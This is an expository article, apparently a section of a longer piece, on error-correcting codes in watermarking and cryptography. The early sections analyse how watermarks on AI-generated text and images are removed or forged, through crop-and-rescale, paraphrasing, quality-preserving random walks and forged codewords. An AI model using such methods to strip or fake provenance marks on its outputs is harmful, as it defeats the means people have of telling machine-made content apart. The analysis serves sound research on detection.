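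Tolerating false alarms doesn't help much. A detector that accepts random strings 10 per cent of the time catches only about 10 per cent of marked texts after this attack.

Francati and colleagues also show that the limit is exact. If the key is a random codeword, a detector can accept any string that differs from that codeword in slightly less than the limiting fraction of positions. Such a scheme would not stay hidden, because it would use the same codeword every time, but it proves that no lower limit applies to all codes.

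A larger alphabet raises the limit only if the text uses it. Mazor and colleagues imagine asking a model for a random sequence of the words "Zero" and "One". The model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the attacker needs to consider only two, so the limit is again one half.

Francati and colleagues also tested an image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song in the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. The generator starts each image from a grid of 16,384 random numbers, and the watermark sets their signs to match a codeword. The detector works backwards from the finished picture to estimate the signs, and gets about 10 per cent of them wrong even if nobody has edited the picture. After noise, blur or colour changes, it got at most 26 per cent wrong, and after heavy JPEG compression, 32 per cent. The watermark remained detectable in all these cases.

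Cropping 15 pixels from each side and enlarging the picture back to its original size brought the error rate close to 50 per cent. Detection failed in every one of more than a thousand trials, although the pictures looked almost unchanged. Francati and colleagues note that the errors from this edit differ from the independent random errors in their theorem.

The watermark that Francati and colleagues call "irretrievable" may only have moved. The picture was 512 pixels wide, so enlarging it shifts the edges outwards by about 15 pixels and leaves the centre in place. Each hidden number corresponds to a square of 8 by 8 pixels, and only about 6 per cent of the picture shifts by less than half a square in both directions. If 90 per cent of the hidden numbers' signs are still correct there and the rest of the signs are random, the overall error rate should be 47.5 per cent. In the example the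 paper shows in detail, it was 48.07 per cent. A detector that tried many possible crops and scales might therefore recover most of the codeword, although an attacker could then distort the picture in less regular ways.

### Insertions, deletions and paraphrases

Inserting one word at the beginning of a text shifts every later word, just as deleting the first bit of 01010101 shifted the rest. A parity check on positions 3, 70 and 400 is then computed from three unrelated symbols.

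Edit distance is a better measure for text than Hamming distance. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another, so adding one word counts as one edit. A code designed for edit distance must be decodable even when the original position of each symbol is unknown.

Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by spreading each codeword bit over a block of text bits that is random except that its majority matches the codeword bit. If deletions fall evenly across the text, the decoder can divide what remains into equal parts, and most parts still overlap the right block enough to have the correct majority. This helps against a known trick where a user asks the model to put emojis at random places between the words and then deletes them. But the proof assumes that the mismatches from embedding occur randomly and independently. Golowich and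 Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, object that decades of linguistics contradict this, because earlier words strongly influence later ones.

Golowich and Moitra's code handles edits that an attacker chooses. Each symbol stands for a position in a hidden binary codeword, so it means the same thing wherever it ends up in the text. But the alphabet needs a symbol for every position, so each token must carry a lot of entropy. Christ and colleagues estimate that realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word.

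The construction by Christ and colleagues needs only a binary alphabet. It writes each codeword symbol in binary together with its position number. For every short stretch of the received text, the decoder lists all the position-and-symbol pairs that a few edits could have turned into that stretch. This produces a list of several candidate symbols for each position. An algorithm for Reed–Solomon codes then finds any codeword that agrees with enough of these lists.

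This scheme tolerates a constant fraction of edits, even when the attacker has the key, but that fraction may be tiny. For text with α bits of entropy per token, the guaranteed fraction scales roughly as α⁷, so halving the entropy divides the fraction by about 128.

*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the new conjecture and relies on the same assumptions as Christ and Gunn. Its scheme also lets anyone make codewords without being able to detect them. The decoder first copies the received bits in a partly random way, repeating some of them, so that k edits usually cause only about k² substitutions. A code for substitutions can then decode the result. But in the binary version, the tolerated share of edits falls towards zero as texts get longer. If the tolerated number of edits grows as the square root of the length, for example,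 a text 100 times as long allows only ten times as many edits.

Edit distance is a poor measure of paraphrasing. Moving a 20-word sentence from the start of a 400-word essay to the end takes 40 edits (20 deletions and 20 insertions), equal to a tenth of the essay's length, even though no sentence has changed. Rewriting every sentence can exceed any limit on edits while preserving the meaning. If a program represents each token as a string of bits, replacing one word with a synonym may cause several bit errors, and these errors are clustered rather than random.

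Golowich and Moitra consider it easy for an attacker to replace 5 per cent of the words with synonyms, and they note that an honest editor may change as much. They see robust watermarks as a defence mainly against "honest" or "lazy" people, such as a student with an essay due in an hour. That aim made more sense when rewriting took effort, because a lazy student can now have a second language model do it.

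### Watermarks in the Sand

*Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper by Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues, proves that under certain premises an attacker with no limit on the number of edits can remove any watermark and keep the quality of the output. Francati and colleagues describe the attack as a long walk through possible answers, in which the attacker repeatedly makes a small change and checks that the answer is still good. Eventually the text is a random good answer to the prompt, unrelated to the one the model gave. A detector that accepted it would also have to accept many answers that never had a watermark.

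The theorem assumes that the attacker can judge the quality of a response. One objection is that anyone with a good enough judge could probably write the answer without help. Christ and colleagues similarly say that a strong enough attacker can create an unmarked response. But judging an essay is often easier than writing one, and Zhang and colleagues argue that having any good answer makes it easier to produce a random good one. If so, a watermarked model always gives some help to people who want unmarked text.

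The attacker also needs a way to make small changes that preserve quality. For ordinary prose, a modest language model can do this by rewriting one sentence at a time. Code and proofs are harder to alter this way, because a small change often breaks them.

The argument also requires that these small steps can lead from the original answer to a random good one. This could fail if the good answers form separate groups with only bad answers between them. For example, a riddle might have two solutions and no acceptable answer in between. Such cases don't help the defender much, because a prompt with few good answers also leaves little room for a watermark.

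The theorem also assumes soundness, meaning that the detector rarely accepts unmarked answers. A developer could drop this requirement, but a detector that often labels human writing as watermarked is of little use.

A more practical objection is cost. Golowich and Moitra describe such attacks as relatively expensive because they query the quality judge so often. Francati and colleagues note that the theorem gives no exact point at which the watermark disappears. Neither limitation offers lasting protection, since each step costs less as models get cheaper.

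Christ and colleagues accept the impossibility result and guarantee robustness only against a bounded number of edits. Their theorem is consistent with *Watermarks in the Sand* because the random walk in that paper eventually exceeds any such bound. A watermark from a pseudorandom code provably survives every attack within its bound, including ones nobody has invented yet, but the proof does not show that exceeding the bound is difficult.

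### Forged watermarks

An attacker may want to add a watermark instead of removing one, for instance to make it look as if a company's model wrote something harmful. Soundness does not rule this out, because it covers only text written without any information about the key, and every watermarked output contains some. In the scheme by Christ and colleagues, publishing the detection key makes this attack easier, because the same key generates codewords. Anyone could then check for the watermark or add it to their own text, though nobody could remove it within the edit budget.

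*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) defines a stronger property called unforgeability, which means that no efficient attacker who has seen many outputs can produce text that is far from all of them and still passes the detector. If the watermark is also robust, text passes if it is close to a real output and fails otherwise.

Ordinary digital signatures are too strict for this purpose because changing a single letter invalidates them. Lin and colleagues combine them with a kind of hash that lets the verifier check, from a short summary of one text, whether another text is close to it. They prove that the watermark is robust and unforgeable even against an attacker who has the verification key, and that nobody without the keys can efficiently detect it. They report no detection rates on real text.

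A watermark that tolerates edits can be abused even if it is unforgeable. Suppose a model writes a long page of medical advice that calls a certain dose safe, and someone changes "safe" to "harmless even for infants". The page is still close to the original, so the watermark should still attribute it to the model. Lin and colleagues therefore add a way to recover the original passage from the marked text, so that a reader can see what the model wrote.

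However, their proof covers only substitutions, and replacing one word with four in this example also inserts three words. Their method could in principle use other measures of closeness, but for edit distance it would need a suitable hash and a way to hide signatures in text so that they survive insertions.

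## Larger attacks, forged codewords and secrecy: what distance alone cannot give

A watermark detector can tolerate errors in almost half the bits because it only has to accept or reject, while a decoder that has to recover the exact message can be guaranteed to tolerate far fewer errors.

### The barrier at half the distance

As the first section showed, a string about midway between two codewords could have come from either. So no decoder can correct every pattern of t + 1 errors, where t is the code's correction radius.

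Letting the decoder choose at random doesn't solve the problem. If it returns one of the two codewords with probability p, it returns the other with probability at most 1 − p, so for one of the two messages it fails at least half the time.

In a linear code, this problem affects every message, because adding the nonzero codeword with the fewest ones to any codeword gives another codeword at distance d. A good decoder may still correct most random patterns of more than t errors, but it isn't guaranteed to correct all of them.

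### What distance costs

A designer who wants a larger t therefore needs a larger d, and theorems limit how large d can be. The simplest is the Singleton bound. Delete the same d − 1 positions from every codeword of a code. The shortened words are still all different, because the originals differed in at least d places. There are at most qⁿ⁻ᵈ⁺¹ strings of the remaining length, so

k ≤ n − d + 1.

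Since d is at least 2t + 1, a code needs at least two check symbols for each error it corrects. Reed–Solomon codes meet this bound exactly, but they need an alphabet with at least n symbols. Long binary codes need more than two check symbols per error.

The Plotkin bound shows how much more. Write the M codewords of a binary code in rows, one above the other. In a column with z ones, z(M − z) pairs of codewords differ, which is at most M²/4. The distances between all pairs therefore add up to at most nM²/4. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, each at distance d or more, so

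dM(M − 1)/2 ≤ nM²/4.

If d is greater than n/2, this rearranges to

M ≤ 2d / (2d − n).

An earlier section used the same kind of count to limit 16-bit codes for ten classes.

To correct any 250 errors in 1,000 bits, a code needs a distance of at least 501. Such a code has at most 501 codewords, so it carries less than nine bits of data. Doubling both the length and the number of errors would add only about one bit.

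For smaller distances, we can group the codewords by their first n − 2d + 1 bits. The bound then applies to the remaining 2d − 1 bits and allows at most 2d codewords in each group. The rate of a long binary code is therefore at most about 1 − 2d/n, or 1 − 4t/n. This is why the rate falls to zero when an attacker can change a quarter of the bits.

BCH codes with 127 bits show the price:

| Errors always corrected | Share of the 127 bits | Data bits | Rate |
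|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 120 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 113 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 99 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 7.9% | 64 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 11.8% | 36 | 0.28 |
| 21 | 16.5% | 29 | 0.23 |
| 31 | 24.4% | 8 | 0.06 |

The first three rows appear in RPTU's *BCH and Hamming Codes*, a German university's online list, and the others follow from the groups of exponents used earlier to check SANAI's code. At the top of the table there is little room for improvement. The code for two errors uses 14 check bits, and counting strings shows that any code of this length that corrects two errors needs at least 13. At the bottom, correcting one more error would require a distance of 65, and the Plotkin bound allows at most 43 codewords at that distance, enough for only five data bits.

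Nobody knows the best possible rate for most distances. For long binary codes that correct errors in any 10 per cent of their bits, Guruswami and colleagues give bounds of 0.28 and 0.53 on the best rate. The upper bound comes from counting the strings around each codeword and equals Shannon's capacity for a channel that flips 10 per cent of the bits at random.

### Several candidates instead of one

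A decoder can handle more changes than half the code's minimum distance if the reader accepts more than one answer. A list decoder returns every codeword within a chosen number of changes of the received string. If the attacker made no more changes than that, the right codeword is on the list.

An earlier example stored the number 12 in the (7,4) code as 0111100. Two flips turned it into 0111010, which the ordinary decoder wrongly corrected to 2. A list decoder that allows two errors returns four numbers: 2, 10, 11 and 12. The list includes the right answer, but the reader needs other information to pick it out, such as knowing that the number is a multiple of 4. Knowing that it stands for a month would not help, because all four numbers are valid months.

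List decoding helps most at low rates. For a Reed–Solomon code of rate R, it works up to an error rate of about 1 − √R, compared with (1 − R)/2 for unique decoding. With 64 message symbols in a codeword of 256, list decoding can handle 128 errors instead of 96. With 223 in 255, there is almost no gain.

For bits, list decoding works at any error rate below one half, but it requires a lot of redundancy near that limit. One family of codes that tolerates an error rate of ½ − γ uses on the order of 1/γ⁴ transmitted bits per message bit. At 40 per cent errors, γ is 0.1, so the sender transmits 10,000 bits per message bit, up to a constant factor.

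An attacker may also choose what else appears on the list. In the Reed–Solomon example, changing 65 well-chosen symbols can bring a false codeword within range of the list decoder. The reader must then use something other than distance to reject it.

### Attackers with limited computing power

In 1994 the computer scientist Richard Lipton proposed studying attackers who can make any changes up to a limit but can do only a feasible amount of computing. *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, by Micali, Peikert and colleagues, describes an earlier scheme for such attackers by Gopalan, Lipton and Ding. The sender scrambles each codeword with a secret shared with the receiver, so that the attacker's chosen errors act like random ones. For bits, this scheme reaches Shannon's rate at any error rate below one half. But each part of the secret can be used for only one message,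 and if the sender and receiver lose track of which part comes next, later messages decode wrongly.

Micali and colleagues' own scheme, from 2005, needs no shared secret. The sender has a private key for signing messages, and everyone, including the attacker, may know the matching public key. It works as follows:

1. The sender adds a counter to the message and signs both.
2. The sender encodes the message, counter and signature together as one codeword.
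3. The receiver list-decodes the received string and discards every candidate without a valid signature.
4. If several candidates remain, the receiver takes the one with the highest counter.

The attacker can't sign a new message, so any false candidate that survives the third step must be an old message, which the counter eliminates. Encoding the signature separately would not work as well, because the attacker could concentrate the errors on it. The signature and counter are short compared with a long message, so they barely reduce the code's rate. The scheme recovers the exact message at the same error rates as list decoding, which for bits means any error rate below one half.

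Micali and colleagues also prove that each part of this arrangement is necessary. If the sender has no secret, the attacker can encode other messages just as the sender would. By the Plotkin bound, any 2n + 1 binary codewords of length n include two that differ in fewer than half their positions, and a receiver given a string midway between those two cannot tell which was sent. If the sender keeps no counter, the attacker can use a string midway between the current codeword and an earlier one. If the attacker has unlimited computing power, it can search for a string that the receiver will misread.

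The higher limit depends on the signatures. If someone learns to forge them, the scheme can do worse than plain decoding. In the Reed–Solomon code with 256 symbols, the distance is 193. A forger looks for a false message whose codeword differs from the real one in about 193 places, and gives it a valid signature and a higher counter. After the forger changes 65 of those places to match the false codeword, the received string is within 128 places of it. Both codewords are then on the list, and the receiver chooses the false one because it has the higher counter. A plain decoder can correct up to 96 changes, so it would have recovered the real message.

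*Transparent error correcting in a computationally bounded world* describes unique decoding with a public random setup and no secret keys, but it relies on a hash function with unusually strong security properties. Shaltiel and Silbak (2016), in *Explicit List-Decodable Codes with Optimal Rate for Computationally Bounded Channels*, let the encoder add its own randomness, but their decoder still returns a list.

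### Writing a whole new codeword

An attacker who can replace a whole codeword, rather than only damage it, can choose a message, encode it and write the result over the original. The result is a valid codeword, so it passes every check. Aggarwal, Dodis and colleagues (2014) point out in *Non-malleable Reductions and Applications* that even error detection is impossible against such an attacker.

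An attacker may need no skill to replace one codeword with another. When a program writes to error-correcting memory in the normal way, the hardware computes the matching check bits, so someone with permission to change a model's weights gets valid codewords automatically.

The usual remedy is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that depends on the message and a secret key. In a simple version, the key is two numbers a and b from 0 to 100, and the tag of a message m is the remainder when am + b is divided by 101. If a = 17 and b = 40, the message 12 gets the tag 42.

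An attacker who sees the message 12 and its tag 42 wants to replace 12 with 13, which requires the tag 42 + a. Every value of a from 0 to 100 is consistent with the tag the attacker saw, each with its own b, so any guess has a 1 in 101 chance of being right. A large enough prime makes that chance as small as desired, and more computing power doesn't improve the attacker's odds.

But the two numbers are safe for only one message, since a second tag would usually let the attacker solve for both. MACs that use one short key for many messages rely on hardness assumptions instead. A tag also doesn't stop the attacker from putting back an old message and its tag, and it can't restore data the attacker has destroyed.

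### Changes made blindly

An attacker who cannot read the data can still alter a message in a linear code undetected, and can know which message bits will change. In the (7,4) code, for example, flipping positions 3, 5 and 6 of any codeword gives another codeword with the first three message bits flipped, so 12 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 12.

In *Detection of Algebraic Manipulation with Applications to Robust Secret Sharing*, Cramer, Dodis and colleagues study storage that an attacker cannot read but can shift by any chosen amount. They call their remedy an algebraic manipulation detection (AMD) code. It needs no key, only fresh randomness during encoding.

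For a single symbol s from a finite field with q elements, we can pick a random r and store three symbols: s, r and their product rs. Suppose the attacker adds a, b and c to them, with a not zero. The reader accepts the result only if

(s + a)(r + b) = rs + c,

which simplifies to ar = c − ab − sb. Exactly one value of r satisfies this equation. The attacker can't see r, so the change goes undetected with probability 1/q, even if the attacker already knows s.

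If each symbol has 64 bits, adding an offset means flipping some set of bits. The code then catches any fixed pattern of flips that alters s, whether it flips one bit or all 192, with a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of failure. This simple code triples the storage and cannot correct errors. Cramer and colleagues give nearly optimal constructions that use much less extra space on longer data.

The assumption about the attacker is easy to violate. An attacker who can read r can choose c to match. One who can overwrite the symbols instead of adding to them can write three zeros, which always pass the check because 0 × 0 = 0. Rowhammer doesn't fit the assumption well either, because it drains charge from memory cells and an empty cell has none to lose. Whether a bit flips therefore depends on its stored value, so the error isn't a fixed offset.

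### Non-malleable codes

Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs (2010), in *Non-Malleable Codes*, cover such attackers by weakening the requirement on the decoder. It may return a wrong message, as long as that message is unrelated to the original.

The designer fixes a class of tampering functions, and the attacker chooses a function f from this class without knowing the fresh randomness the encoder will use. Then f turns the stored codeword into another string. The code is non-malleable if decoding the altered string gives either the original message or a result, possibly an error signal, whose probability distribution is essentially the same for every original message.

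Dziembowski and colleagues construct an efficient code against attackers who treat each bit separately. Such an attacker may keep a bit, flip it, or set it to 0 or 1, and may tamper with every bit in the codeword. These attacks include draining memory cells, provided the effect on each bit doesn't depend on the others.

This guarantee is useful for a stored cryptographic key. An attacker who could change the key in some known way and watch the device use it might work out the original, but an unrelated key reveals nothing about it. The guarantee would be of little use to someone storing a model's weights, because an attack could still leave them with unrelated weights.

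No code can be non-malleable against every function. Because the encoder and decoder are public, for any code there is a function that decodes the stored string, adds 1 to the message and encodes the sum. It turns 12 into 13, for example. The new message always differs from the original but depends on it. A code can therefore be non-malleable only against a class of functions that excludes this one. An attacker who has to handle each bit separately can't compute this function, because decoding requires looking at many bits together.

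The possible classes are still large. Cheraghchi and Guruswami show in *Capacity of Non-Malleable Codes* that a suitable code exists for any fixed class of up to 2^(2^(αn)) functions on n bits, for some α below 1. The set of all programs up to a given length is far smaller, so a code can withstand every tampering program up to a chosen size. However, its encoder and decoder together must then be too large to fit inside such a program.

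Other codes assume the attacker can't see the whole codeword at once. Chattopadhyay and Zuckerman, in *Non-Malleable Codes Against Constant Split-State Tampering*, divide the codeword into a fixed number of parts. The attacker can change each part in any way, but without seeing the others. A designer might store the parts on separate machines, which again raises the question of whether one attacker can control several machines at once.

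The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Tampering it covers | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d, used for detection | Any change to at most d − 1 symbols | None on knowledge or computing | Detects the change |
| MAC | Any change, including a new codeword | Attacker lacks the key | Detects anything but an old message |
| AMD code | Adding any offset | Attacker can't read the stored data | Almost always detects the change |
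| Non-malleable code | Any function in a chosen class | Class excludes decoding and re-encoding | Original or unrelated message |

### What a few symbols reveal

Peikert's *Cryptographic error correction* quotes a saying that "cryptography is about concealing information, and coding theory is about revealing it". The (7,4) code conceals nothing, since positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 contain the message itself. Measuring secrecy requires a different number, related to minimum distance.

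Every linear code has a dual code, which consists of all its parity checks, each written as a string that marks the positions it covers. The dual distance, d⊥, is the smallest number of positions covered by any nonempty check. If we pick a codeword at random, any d⊥ − 1 of its symbols are independent and uniformly random. This is because any pattern among a set of symbols in a linear code comes from a check on those symbols alone, and every nonempty check covers at least d⊥ positions.

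A code's distance and dual distance can be very different. The five-fold repetition code has distance 5, but any two bits of a codeword are equal, so its dual distance is only 2. Its dual, which consists of all five-bit strings with an even number of ones, has distance 2 and dual distance 5. Any four bits of a random codeword from the dual are therefore independent and uniformly random, although the dual can't correct even a single error.

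We can use this to divide a secret between two people. Here are nine codewords from a small Reed–Solomon code over the symbols 0, 1 and 2, which Guruswami and colleagues give as an example:

000, 111, 222, 012, 120, 201, 021, 102, 210.

The three symbols of each codeword add up to a multiple of 3. To share the secret 1, a dealer picks at random from the codewords that start with 1, which are 111, 120 and 102. Alice gets the second symbol and Bob gets the third. Whatever the secret is, each of them is equally likely to see 0, 1 or 2, so neither learns anything about it alone. Together they can find the one first symbol that makes the sum a multiple of 3, which is the secret.

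With more people, the scheme can also correct false shares. Take a random polynomial of degree at most 2, with arithmetic modulo 11, whose value at 0 is the secret, and give seven people its values at 1 to 7. Any three people can recover the secret, but two learn nothing about it. The seven shares form a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code with minimum distance 5, so if everyone submits a share, the group can correct up to two false ones.

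Secrecy and correction compete for the same seven shares. If p people together must learn nothing, and the group must correct t false shares, then this kind of scheme requires

2t + p ≤ 6.

Keeping the secret from any four people leaves room to correct only one false share. Keeping it from any six leaves room for none.

A false share can sometimes be detected even when it can't be corrected. If Alice adds 1 to her share, she lowers the recovered secret by 1 (modulo 3) without knowing what the secret is. An AMD code detects this kind of blind offset. If the dealer uses a larger field and shares s, r and rs instead of s alone, Alice has almost no chance of changing the secret unnoticed.

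### Probes and faults in hardware

Chip designers use similar codes to protect secret values from attackers who probe wires or disturb them with a laser. This technique, called masking, uses fresh randomness to spread each secret bit over several wires, so that no single wire holds it.

The (7,4) code gives a small example. Eight of its 16 codewords have an even number of ones and eight have an odd number. To store a 0, the chip picks one of the even codewords at random, and to store a 1, it picks one of the odd ones. The even codewords form a smaller code whose dual is the full (7,4) code, so the smaller code has dual distance 3. An attacker who probes any two wires therefore reads two independent, uniformly random bits, whatever the secret bit is.

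Three well-chosen wires, such as the first three, are enough to reveal whether a codeword has an even or odd number of ones. The first three bits of the even codeword 0111100 contain two ones, and those of the odd codeword 0101010 contain one. In every codeword, the first three bits contain an even number of ones exactly when the whole codeword does.

The minimum distance d of the full code determines how many faults the chip can handle. Here d is also 3, so the chip can detect any two flipped wires or correct one. The dual distance of the code that supplies the randomness determines how many probes the chip can withstand.

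The two budgets are not entirely separate, because a fault can also act as a probe. An attacker who forces a wire to 0 and watches for an alarm learns whether the wire carried a 1. Both budgets count wires, but a measurement of the chip's total power consumption combines all seven at once, and the dual distance alone does not determine how much this reveals.

### Encryption based on decoding

Code-based encryption also uses error correction for secrecy, but here the attacker sees every symbol. Robert McEliece proposed the best-known scheme in 1978. The receiver picks a code with a fast decoder and publishes a scrambled description of it that looks like a random linear code. Anyone can then send a message by encoding it with that description and deliberately adding errors. The receiver undoes the scrambling and corrects the errors, while an attacker has to decode what seems to be a code without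 structure.

McEliece suggested codewords of 1,024 bits with 524 message bits and 50 errors. An attacker can pick 524 positions at random, and if none of them contains an error, ordinary algebra usually reveals the message. The chance of avoiding all 50 errors is about 1 in 10¹⁶. Researchers refined this guessing method and broke the original parameters in 2008. Newer versions use longer codes.

Distance guarantees only that the owner can decrypt. Secrecy rests on the belief that decoding is hard without the hidden structure. HQC relies on the same belief, with a somewhat different construction. Decoding an arbitrary linear code is NP-hard, but that is a worst-case result and doesn't prove that these particular codes are hard to decode. Adding more errors would make the attacker's guess less likely to succeed, but the owner's decoder can correct only 50.
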